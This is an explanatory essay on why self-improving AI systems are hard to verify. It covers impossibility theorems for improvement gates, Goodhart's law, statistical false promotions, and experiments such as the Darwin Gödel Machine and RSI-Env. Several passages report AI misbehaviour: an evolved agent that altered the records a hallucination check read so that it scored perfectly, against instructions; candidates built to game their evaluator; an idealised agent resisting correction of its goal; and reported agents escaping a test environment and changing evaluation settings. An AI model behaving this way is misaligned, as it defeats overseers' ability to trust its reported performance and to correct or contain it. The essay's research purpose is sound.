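Demski and colleagues ask when an agent has no motive to change itself. One of their theorems covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation, in a world where payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour and payoff without it. They find this unsatisfying because a realistic agent can't settle all its decisions at once. Their theorem for an agent that decides one case at a time assumes, in effect, that the agent already thinks its own decisions are good. They describe their results as sketches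 that are a long way from giving practical advice.

Even a complete theory of this kind would show only that an agent is content to stay as it is or to hand over to a successor of the same kind, whereas the developer wants to know whether a changed version is more capable. The proof also gets harder as the improvement gets larger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a more capable helper must be in some sense bigger than the agent it helps, so the agent is poorly placed to supervise it. The agent can't work out the helper's decisions in advance and must trust them on general grounds. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treat this kind of trust as the central requirement, since successors may be far more intelligent than the system that reasons about them. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as ones that accept any outcome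 above a set threshold.

### Rice's theorem

A developer outside the system could avoid Löb's obstacle by using stronger axioms than the system does. But no automatic procedure can decide everything about programs, whoever runs it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Behaviour here means the output, if any, that a program gives for each input. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which are easy to settle.

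Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Given any program H, we can build a candidate that runs H, ignores the result, and then behaves like an agent that fixes all 50 bugs. The candidate is much better than the coding agent if H stops, and fixes nothing if H never stops. A gate that judged every candidate correctly could therefore be used to decide whether any program stops, so no such gate can exist.

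### A candidate built to defeat its gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply this reasoning to self-improvement loops. They represent every agent as a program. The score J stands for what the developer really wants, and in their simplest version it looks at a single input, the number 0:

- J(p) = 1 if program p, given the input 0, stops and outputs 1.
- J(p) = 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops.

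Program q is an improvement on program p if J(q) is greater than J(p). The gate V takes both programs as input and must always return either 1, to accept the change from p to q, or 0, to reject it. Moser and colleagues call the gate sound if it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. For the coding agent, a sound gate makes no false promotions.

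Now let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0, and let q be a program that, given the input 0, runs the gate on the pair (p, q). If the gate accepts, q outputs 0, and if it rejects, q outputs 1. So q needs a copy of the gate and of its own code. A theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.

The gate can do one of two things:

1. It accepts q. Then q outputs 0, so J(q) = 0 and q is no better than p. The gate has accepted a change that isn't an improvement, so it is not sound.
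2. It rejects q. Then q outputs 1, so J(q) = 1 and q is better than p. The gate has rejected a real improvement, so it is not complete.

Every gate that always reaches a verdict therefore misjudges at least one candidate. The argument works for any score, not just J, that depends only on a program's behaviour and can take two values, one better than the other. Expected reward and benchmark success rate both qualify, as long as they ignore running time.

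Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem and that the techniques are old. They add a specific candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted, a worst case of a system that games its evaluator. They also provide versions of their main proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

### Searching, randomising and hiding the gate

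A developer might need only a procedure that reads the improver's code and returns one real improvement whenever the improver's list of proposals contains any, rather than a correct verdict on every candidate. Moser and colleagues prove that this is impossible too. They build an improver whose first proposal is a program q and whose other proposals are all copies of the current program p. Given the input 0, q runs the procedure on the improver and outputs 0 if the procedure picked q, and 1 otherwise. If the procedure picks q, then q is not an improvement. If it picks a copy of p or nothing, then q is a real improvement and the procedure has missed it.

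Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always stops, and gives the wrong verdict on any pair of programs with probability at most 1/3. Because it always stops, it can follow only finitely many sequences of coin flips. A deterministic program can try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when it is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which no deterministic program can be.

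Hiding the gate's code prevents an improver from copying it into a candidate, but the candidate that defeats the gate still exists. The protection also weakens over time, because an improver that sees which of its proposals succeed can learn to predict the gate. Remembering earlier proposals doesn't protect the gate either, since for each state of its memory there is a candidate that defeats it. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always returns a verdict, but they also don't show whether people would judge any better.

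No gate can be both sound, accepting only real improvements, and complete, accepting all of them. Either guarantee is easy to meet alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful sound gate accepts only changes that come with a valid proof of improvement, and Moser and colleagues place the Gödel machine in this class. They prove that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. A proof that q is better than p must also show that p scores 0, and there may be no proof of that when p scores 0 because it runs forever. The theorem gives no estimate of how much progress a cautious developer would lose, because it doesn't establish how many of the missed improvements anyone would ever propose.

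### What time limits restore, and what they don't

The difficulty disappears if the developer sets limits in advance. The bounded score counts an output only if it arrives within T steps, and the gate considers at most B proposals, each produced within its own time limit. The gate can then run every candidate for T steps and return the first one that beats the current program. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always stops, returns only candidates that raise the bounded score, and returns one whenever one is available. The trick candidate no longer works because it has to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the T steps it is allowed.

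The same approach extends to agents that interact with an environment, under stricter conditions. There must be finitely many actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, a cap on computing per step, and probabilities and rewards that a program can calculate exactly as fractions. The gate can then calculate the expected reward by going through every possible history. With 10 possible observations at each of 100 steps, there could be 10^100 histories, so the score may be impractical to calculate even though it is computable in principle.

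The guarantees also apply only to the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the bounded score and lower the true one. The version below has six tasks. Its gate counts only answers that arrive in time, and the true score also counts late answers.

| Version | Right, in time | Right, but late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
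| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After round 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After round 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In each round, the new version answers one more task quickly and gives up on another that the previous version solved slowly. The gate accepts every change because each new version scores better on the gate's measure. No candidate refers to the gate or tries to deceive it.

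The example is artificial, since the original solves everything and still scores zero, but a coding agent under pressure to finish quickly could plausibly make the same trade. The loss is limited in this model because every task solved in time also counts towards the true score, so the true score can never fall below the bounded one. This guarantee covers only the six tested tasks, and it fails if a system can pass a test without doing the task. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally rerunning the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss. It is an open question how fast the loss can grow when the improver adapts to the schedule of these checks.

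### Certifying general intelligence

Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to prove that no computable procedure can correctly certify generality for every agent. A corollary extends the result to procedures inside the agent. If an agent contained a perfect test of generality, an outsider could copy the test and use it on every other agent, which the first result rules out. Majumdar concludes that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" when it relies on a system certifying its own generality.

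The corollary is narrower than this conclusion, because it rules out only a test that is right about all agents, and a self-improving system needs to be right only about its own successors. For any single agent the correct answer is either yes or no, so one of two one-line programs prints it. The hard part is knowing which of the two is correct, and an agent might have good grounds for deciding that in a particular case.

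The proof also has a gap. Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's definition admits only agents that stay within a fixed budget. Running such an agent until its budget is used up shows what it does on a task. If there are finitely many tasks and their environments meet the conditions that Moser and colleagues set, a program can calculate the agent's scores and check them against the definition. The proof would work for agents without a budget, but then "general" would no longer have Majumdar's meaning. If the definition covers infinitely many tasks, a program may be unable to settle borderline cases, but Majumdar would need a different argument to show this.

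### Do finite computers escape?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that theorems about programs with unlimited memory remain relevant to real computers, whose memory is finite. The paper is about certifying that a system is safe, but much of the mathematics would apply equally to certifying that it is capable.

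A verifier can check one fixed finite system by going through all its possible states, though there may be far too many of them. Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, a finite game with around 10^44 positions. The question becomes undecidable when it covers finite systems of every size, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. His proof describes a program's run as a grid of time steps and memory cells. The program stops exactly when some finite grid fits the description, so a general method for deciding whether any finite grid fits would solve the halting problem.

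A developer who fixes the memory and the time limit doesn't need a procedure that works for systems of every size, so the only remaining obstacle is the computation required. Gumbau Mezquita overstates this obstacle. The paper assumes that P and PSPACE differ, meaning that some problems solvable with modest memory can't be solved in modest time, and infers that checking some properties must take exponential time. But the assumption only rules out time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. The result also concerns the hardest properties, and many others take little computation to check.

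Gumbau Mezquita claims that no algorithm can decide whether a self-modifying system known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification. The theorem behind this claim does not imply it, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a system is safe if it answers every input, and the modification makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe system becomes unsafe, so predicting the result is trivial. The claim does hold for some other modifications. Suppose the new version works as before until it reaches an input to which the old version would answer 1, and then never answers again. It stays safe only if the old version never answers 1, and no algorithm can decide that for every system.

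Another theorem in the paper covers any verifier that tests a system on a finite set of inputs and passes it if it gets them all right. For each such verifier, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of modified systems that pass every check and fail on all other inputs. The construction depends on knowing the inputs in advance, so a developer can block it by drawing the test tasks at random after the new version is final.

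Gumbau Mezquita also argues that more capable supervisors don't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to examine everything a general system might do would itself have to be a general system, and would need checking in turn. This is a good objection to certifying arbitrary systems by inspection, but it is weaker when the system has to supply its own proof, because a small, simple program can check a proof that a much larger program was needed to find.

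### Changes that come with a proof

All these impossibility results concern procedures that must work for every program, including programs someone would write only to defeat the procedure. The patch that adds line numbers doesn't contain a copy of the gate, and the theorems don't imply that a gate will misjudge it. The worst case becomes more relevant as systems get better at predicting their evaluators. Moser and colleagues make the same distinction and say that their results do not show that any particular system is broken.

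A developer can also allow only changes that are easy to verify. Suppose the coding agent proposes a faster routine for searching its log files. The gate could require a proof that the new routine returns the same results as the old one for every input and never takes more steps. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the gate only has to check the submitted proof and can reject any routine without one. The proof needs no axioms about future bug reports. If it is valid, the new routine is at least as good for every mix of tasks, as long as the developer cares only about results and speed.

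Few of the changes that improve today's agents are of this kind. A new prompt, a note in memory or an update to the model's parameters changes what the agent does, and whether the new behaviour is better depends on the model and on the tasks that users bring, so the developer has to rely on samples. If a version fails on 5% of the tasks in some distribution, it has only about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tasks drawn from it at random. This does not conflict with the proof about randomised gates, which concerns a true score with no time limit, whereas a sample measures performance within a time limit on the distribution it came from. Sampling always leaves some chance of error, and a developer who accepts many changes must keep that chance small over the whole series.

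## Why is "become more intelligent" hard to give as a goal?

A loop selects for performance on whatever tasks someone chose for comparing versions. The developer of the coding agent could write "become more intelligent" at the top of its prompt, and those words might influence which edits the language model proposes. But the gate would still accept whichever version fixed more of the 50 bugs, whatever else had changed. This problem adds to the one that Moser and colleagues proved, because their theorem takes the true score as given, and nobody has written down a true score for intelligence.

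Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who build self-improving agents at Cambridge and NVIDIA, wrote in a 2026 blog post that the test "does not merely measure progress, it defines it". When they kept the evaluation fixed, a long enough search stalled because all the strong candidates looked about equally good. A harder test would restart the search, but somebody has to decide what it should measure. They give the example of two coding benchmarks built in 2026 to separate the leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on DeepSWE, whose tasks models can't have memorised. Anthropic's Claude did better on FrontierCode, which measures whether a project could accept the code and not just whether it passes tests. A loop selecting on DeepSWE could therefore keep changes that a loop selecting on FrontierCode would discard.

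### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now use "Goodhart's law" for almost any case in which pursuing a measure spoils it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this can happen, all of which can affect a self-improving system.

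Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on a noisy measure. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus a random error, so a very high score usually reflects both real quality and luck. Suppose the real effects of the coding agent's proposed changes average zero, with a standard deviation of two bugs, and luck adds an error with the same standard deviation. A change that appears to fix six more bugs will then fix three more on average. No inexact measure avoids this, but *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest variant to beat, because a developer who knows the size of the noise can discount the score. In this simple model, the highest-scoring change is still the best one to pick.

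Extremal Goodhart appears when selection pushes a system outside the range in which the measure worked. Among versions that fix between 15 and 30 of the 50 bugs, a higher total probably goes with more skill. After several hundred rounds, the loop may arrive at a version that fixes 48 because its memory is full of notes about those projects. The total is then a poor guide to how the agent would do on anyone else's bugs. *Embedded Agency* explains that this variant is harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. The developer's earlier evidence all comes from the range where the measure worked.

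In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies what happens when a language model optimises against a learned scorer, and gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the scorer may learn to reward length, and the model then writes longer answers that are no better. A coding agent whose patches go to a reviewing model could raise its score the same way by adding "explain every patch at length" to its own prompt. In the crudest causal case, metric manipulation, someone sets the score directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

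Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, until people started breeding cobras to collect the money. An improver whose only reward is the gate score has the same incentive as the breeders. If the score depends on something the developer assumed would stay constant, such as a file that the tests read, changing that file may be easier than becoming a better programmer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect their 2022 experiments to capture this variant because their models were too weak to carry out such strategies, but they warned that later models might be able to.

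*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that its regressional variant is far from what the original law was about. Both complaints seem fair, but the distinctions still help developers because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. For example, adding test tasks reduces noise but doesn't stop an agent from editing the grader.

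The size of the error matters as well as its source. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, which describes how often the two differ by a huge amount. While ordinary run-to-run variation of a few bugs has a thin tail, a grader with a rare fault that gives full marks to broken work has a long one, and a loop that tries enough candidates will eventually find the fault.

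### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Most of these effects appear in one well-documented system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's demand for proof with tests on coding benchmarks. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, which runs on a language model that never changes and has two tools, one for shell commands and one that can only view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration works as follows:

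1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours high scorers and agents with few descendants, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it does reasonably well, it attempts more.
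5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

A lower score does not exclude a child, so the score only guides the search. On one benchmark, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, which always modified the latest agent. This version did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder.

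After 80 iterations, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agent had learned to view files by line, replace small pieces of text, and make several attempts and choose among them. On Polyglot, a set of shorter tasks in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark, where they solved 14.2% and 30.7% of the tasks, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. Regressional Goodhart predicts a drop like this, although 50 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

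Zhang and colleagues' transfer tests are the strongest evidence that their system learned more than how to do well on its benchmarks. They took the best SWE-bench agent, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and swapped in other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it solved 33.0%, compared with 23.0%. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% of the agent that evolved there. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the starting agent.

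Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements reflect "general skill acquisition". That is fair if "general" means general within programming, the only field they tested. They treat benchmark gains as necessary but insufficient evidence of general progress in AI. They also state that their design relies on the assumption that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding, and that better coding indicates a better ability to self-modify. Each of these steps makes the score a less direct measure of the goal.

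In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different objective. Their language model sometimes invented the results of tools it had never run, such as reporting that tests had passed. They wrote a check that detected invented results and scored each agent from 0 to 2, then ran the system for 150 iterations. One agent scored 1.67 legitimately, in part by filtering invented results out of the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications without solving the problem. Against instructions, it had altered the records the check relied on, so the check found nothing wrong.

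This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra case and doesn't require intent to deceive. A gate based only on the score would have ranked the agent that disabled the check above the one that reduced the fault. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and they report that this kind of failure was more frequent when they left the code visible.

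### An open-ended goal, a capability or a benchmark

Perhaps a developer could avoid the problem by giving the agent the general goal in words and scoring nothing along the way. *RSI-Env*, the environment whose controller checks only that a replacement works, tests this directly. Its starting system was Qwen3.8-27B, a language model of moderate size, with a minimal harness, and each run allowed ten rounds of up to three hours. The goal came in three forms:

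- An open goal told the agent to improve its capabilities in whatever direction it chose, without losing existing ones. The agent had to find its own evidence of progress.
- A capability goal named reasoning, knowledge or the use of tools, but no benchmark.
- A benchmark goal named a test and allowed the agent to ask for its score on it.

The researchers then measured the final systems on four tests that had not been used to decide which changes to accept. GPQA Diamond has 198 hard science questions, AIME 2026 has 30 competition mathematics problems, Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 practical computing tasks, and the SimpleQA sample has 500 short factual questions. The table gives the percentage correct. A Terminal-Bench task counts as correct if the system solved it at least once in three attempts. Each figure in the bottom row comes from a separate run that targeted that benchmark.

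| Goal | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Open | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Use of tools | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |
| The named benchmark | | 60.0 | 18.0 | 65.6 |

The open goal brought the largest gain on science questions, 8 points, but the agent lost 4.8 points on the factual questions in SimpleQA. Whether it became more capable depends on how much weight each test gets, as with agents A and B earlier. A developer who cares only about these two tests should prefer the old version if SimpleQA carries more than 62.5% of the weight. In almost 29 hours, the agent made only one accepted change, to its harness, and spent the rest of the time on its own tests and on analysing failures.

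Naming a capability in the goal did not reliably produce the largest gain in that capability. The reasoning goal left the mathematics score unchanged, while the tool-use goal raised it by almost 17 points. The knowledge goal worked as intended on SimpleQA, which rose to 85% after a harness change and to 88% after the updated system trained its model on 48 examples it had written, but GPQA Diamond fell by more than 12 points. Naming the benchmark gave the best result on Terminal-Bench and by far the worst on SimpleQA, 16.4 points below the starting system. Access to the score could not prevent that drop, because the controller would accept a new version whether it was better or worse.

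Stronger improvers did not solve the problem either. The researchers repeated the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra making the changes to the smaller system. Given the open goal, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a system that scored lower than the original on all four tests. Across all three improvers and the four goals that named no benchmark, at least one score fell in each of the 12 runs, even though the agent had instructions to preserve its other abilities.

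Some of these differences are probably luck. Each combination had one run, and a single task accounts for more than a point on Terminal-Bench, so the fall from 12.4% to 9.0% on that benchmark amounts to three tasks. The 12-point loss on GPQA Diamond is harder to dismiss. The experiment does show that an open goal still needs a proxy, which the agent chooses instead of the developer. The agent can't act on "improve your capabilities" without evidence of progress, so it writes its own tests and uses them as the proxy.

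### Would an agent keep the goal it started with?

An agent that writes its own tests may also be able to rewrite its goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask when an ideal agent would do so. Their agent's utility function gives each moment a value between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the total, with later moments counting for less. At every step, the agent can replace its utility function or its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions.

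One of their examples is a chess program that discovers a fault in its interface, through which it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a constant value of 1 adds up to 10. Suppose also that honest play is worth 0.6 per step, or 6 in total, and that a program which no longer cares about chess would earn 0.1 per step by the original standard, or 1 in total. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

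- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It expects 10 from the switch and 6 from playing on, so it switches.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but does not realise that the switch will change how it plays. It expects 6 either way, so it is indifferent and may switch by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and foresees that its successor would stop trying. It expects 1 from the switch and 6 from playing on, so it refuses.

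Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as running the same policy faster. The reward-maximising agent that accepted the Simpleton Gambit in Orseau and Ring's thought experiment failed in a similar way to the hedonistic agent.

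The theorem is less useful than it seems to a developer who wants general capability, because it shows that the agent will preserve whatever goal it started with. A realistic agent whose utility function is "fix more of these 50 bugs" would keep that proxy. As Everitt and colleagues point out, it would also resist a developer who noticed the mistake and tried to correct it. The theorem does not cover tampering with inputs either. The chess program would leave its utility function alone, but it might still alter the chessboard software to report wins. The proof also assumes an explicit utility maximiser that knows exactly what each modification will do, which present language-model agents are not.

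Access to the grader is already a practical concern. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and gained access to a computer cluster inside the company, as The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. On 19 July some agents changed evaluation settings, according to an OpenAI account that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

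### Replacing the evaluator at checkpoints

An evaluator may also need to change, because some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test, and a fixed test stops being useful once every candidate passes it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets agents and evaluators improve together under rules meant to keep scores comparable.

The system keeps an archive of workspaces, each containing agents that do tasks, evaluators that grade the work, and an agent that edits the whole workspace. It divides the search into epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades every task agent by the same standard. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them against the anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers. The anchor is a set of real accept and reject decisions for a paper reviewer, and a set of human marks for a grader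 of mathematical proofs.

The system can replace an evaluator only at a checkpoint between epochs, and only if a rival beats it on the anchor. It compares cautious estimates of accuracy, each roughly the value that the evaluator's true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. A reviewer that judged 18 of 20 cases correctly gets about 0.73, and one that judged 85 of 100 correctly gets about 0.78, so the second wins despite its lower raw score. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control experiment, new evaluators barely changed the ranking of agents. Checkpoints become rarer as the run continues, which limits how much old work must be graded again.

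If the system measures accuracy on all the anchor cases exactly, each new evaluator must score higher than the one it replaces, so accuracy on those cases can't fall. If its estimates may be wrong by up to 3 points, a new evaluator could be up to 6 points less accurate than the old one. Neither guarantee covers work unlike the anchor cases.

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed. The table shows the best agents each search found.

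| Task | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, held-out tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, held-out tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Paper writing, mean acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs, mean mark out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are the most convincing because they come from executable tests that neither search had seen. On both benchmarks, the agents already had tests to guide them, and an evolving code reviewer added a second opinion. The Polyglot gain is small, but the search reached it with fewer tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

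The results for papers and proofs need more caution, because no human expert judged the output and AI graders can share a bias. One of the four paper reviewers accepted 86% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 5%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are included. One of the four was the system's own reviewer, but without it the average acceptance rate still rises from about 26% to 44%. Without the system's own grader, the best proof writer scores 4.03, which is higher than the one from the fixed-evaluator search (3.60) but only about the same as a hand-designed prover (4.08). Finding that proof writer took about four times as many tokens as the fixed-evaluator search used, and when the two searches used more similar numbers of tokens, they did equally well.

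The best argument for letting evaluators evolve comes from a fault that Iacob and colleagues found in the fixed-evaluator search, whose reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. They collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate, around 30%, and agreed with the anchor 80% of the time. It was less accurate on the anchor than the more lenient reviewer, so the improvement came from an objective that the anchor did not contain.

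Iacob and colleagues write that "The anchor bounds what evaluator evolution can achieve." Evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and even a good anchor limits them to the distinctions it already makes. Going beyond those distinctions requires extra objectives, like the one about AI-written papers, which people devised after noticing a particular fault. For "become more intelligent", the anchor would have to be a collection of systems, or changes to systems, with correct judgments of which are more intelligent. Nobody has such a collection, and building one would require settling the disputes about tasks and weights that the loop was supposed to avoid.

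## How can a developer tell a real gain from a lucky score?

Even after a developer has settled which tasks count and how to weight them, the gate can't run every version on every such task. It scores a sample instead, and part of any score on a sample is luck. An agent that can fix 40% of all bugs of a certain kind will fix between 17 and 23 of a random 50 only about two-thirds of the time. One noisy score does little harm, but a self-improvement loop compares many and keeps the high ones, which are the conditions under which regressional Goodhart occurs.

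### How worthless changes get through

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three sources. One is picking the best of several candidates. If a gate tests eight worthless candidates in a round, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one passes about 34% of the time. When several pass, the gate promotes the one with the highest score, which is probably the luckiest.

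Testing over many rounds also produces false gains. A gate that tests one worthless candidate per round at the same 5% level will accept about ten of them in 200 rounds. Both problems would arise even if the developer used new tasks every time, and statisticians have standard corrections for them. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. But these corrections assume that nobody used earlier results on the same tasks to design the candidates.

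A self-improvement loop breaks that assumption, because earlier results shape its later candidates. Suppose a test has 200 yes/no questions, and someone fills in 101 answer sheets by tossing a coin. The examiner reveals only whether each sheet scored above half. The test-taker keeps the sheets that did, reverses every answer on the sheets that didn't, and then submits the majority answer to each question. The resulting sheet will score about 71% on the test and 50% on any other questions. Picking the best of the 101 sheets would have given about 59% on the test.

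Sun and colleagues prove a related result for gates that promote any candidate whose gain exceeds a threshold. A proposer that sees only the gate's decisions can collect harmless-looking changes that the test set happens to favour, and combine them into a worthless candidate that almost certainly passes. Preventing this requires raising the threshold as the gate promotes more candidates.

### A loop with nothing to find

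Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate how many changes a simple gate accepts when every proposal is only as good as the original. The gate scores the original and each proposal, and accepts a proposal if it scores higher than the current version, so the current version always has the highest score so far. Because all the systems are equally good, each is equally likely to have the top score. The first proposal therefore has a 1/2 chance of acceptance, the second has 1/3, and the 99th has 1/100. These chances add up to an average of 4.2 accepted changes from 99 proposals, and 6.5 from 1,000.

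Suppose a self-modifying system tests 99 changes, none of which affects its true accuracy, and always keeps the version with the highest score. The final version then has the highest of 100 scores, including the original's. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the true value. On 200 pass/fail tasks at 50% accuracy, the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the average false gain is about 9 points. A fair audit on new tasks would find an average gain of zero.

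The false gain depends on the total number of candidates the gate scores, so 99 proposals in one round inflate the score as much as 99 rounds with one proposal each. The coding agent made only three proposals. Under the same assumptions, if none of them had made a real difference, the gate would still have accepted about one on average, and the agent's score would have risen by an average of 3.6 bugs. The gate accepted two and the score rose by seven, so luck could plausibly explain half of the agent's progress.

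Chen, Zhu and Zheng assume that the errors in the 100 scores are independent. In practice, versions attempt the same tasks, and two that differ by a small patch mostly pass and fail the same ones, so they share much of their luck, which cancels out in a comparison. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.75, the false gain would halve to about 4.4 points. The number of accepted changes would stay near 4.2, because the order of the scores would still be random. With perfectly correlated errors, the gate would accept nothing. Proposals tailored to earlier results can increase the false gain, as the answer sheets show. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore present their result as a reference point, not a limit.

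Real systems show this effect. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite Athanor, a system that automates research on model training. Its developers re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates with new random seeds, and in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. If the first scores were no luckier than the later ones, a split at least this lopsided would happen about three times in a thousand.

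A developer can measure the effect in a particular loop with a null control, which runs the same loop with the useful information removed. The developer might shuffle the scores among the candidates, or replace each proposal with an edit that can't help, such as rewording a code comment. Any gain measured this way is false. If the coding agent's total still rose by three or four bugs in the control, the developer should discount the original seven accordingly. Inert edits give a low estimate, though, because they only show how much the score varies between runs of the same agent. A real edit also changes which tasks the agent passes, which gives the gate more lucky scores to select.

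Only 19% of the self-improvement studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined report a null control. The same share use a noise-aware acceptance rule, which accounts for uncertainty before accepting a change.

### Asking for more than a higher total

The simplest rule that accounts for noise is to run each candidate several times and compare the averages. Averaging reduces the effect of variation between runs, but a few hundred comparisons will still produce some lucky winners. A better rule also specifies how much evidence is enough.

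*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a gate that decides whether to accept a candidate by placing a series of bets on it. The gate runs the candidate and the current version on the same tasks and ignores those that both pass or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half its current stake on the candidate at each remaining task. The stake grows by 50% if only the candidate passes the task and falls by 50% if only the current version does. The gate accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are at best fair, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The gate can therefore check the stake after every task and stop early without raising the chance of accepting a candidate that is no better above 5%.

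Eight wins in a row are enough to raise the stake to 20, and so are ten wins with one loss. The coding agent's line numbers raised its total from 20 fixed bugs to 24. If they fixed four more bugs and broke none, the stake would reach only about 5, so the gate would reject the change. The line numbers were probably a real improvement, but four more fixed bugs are too few to show it.

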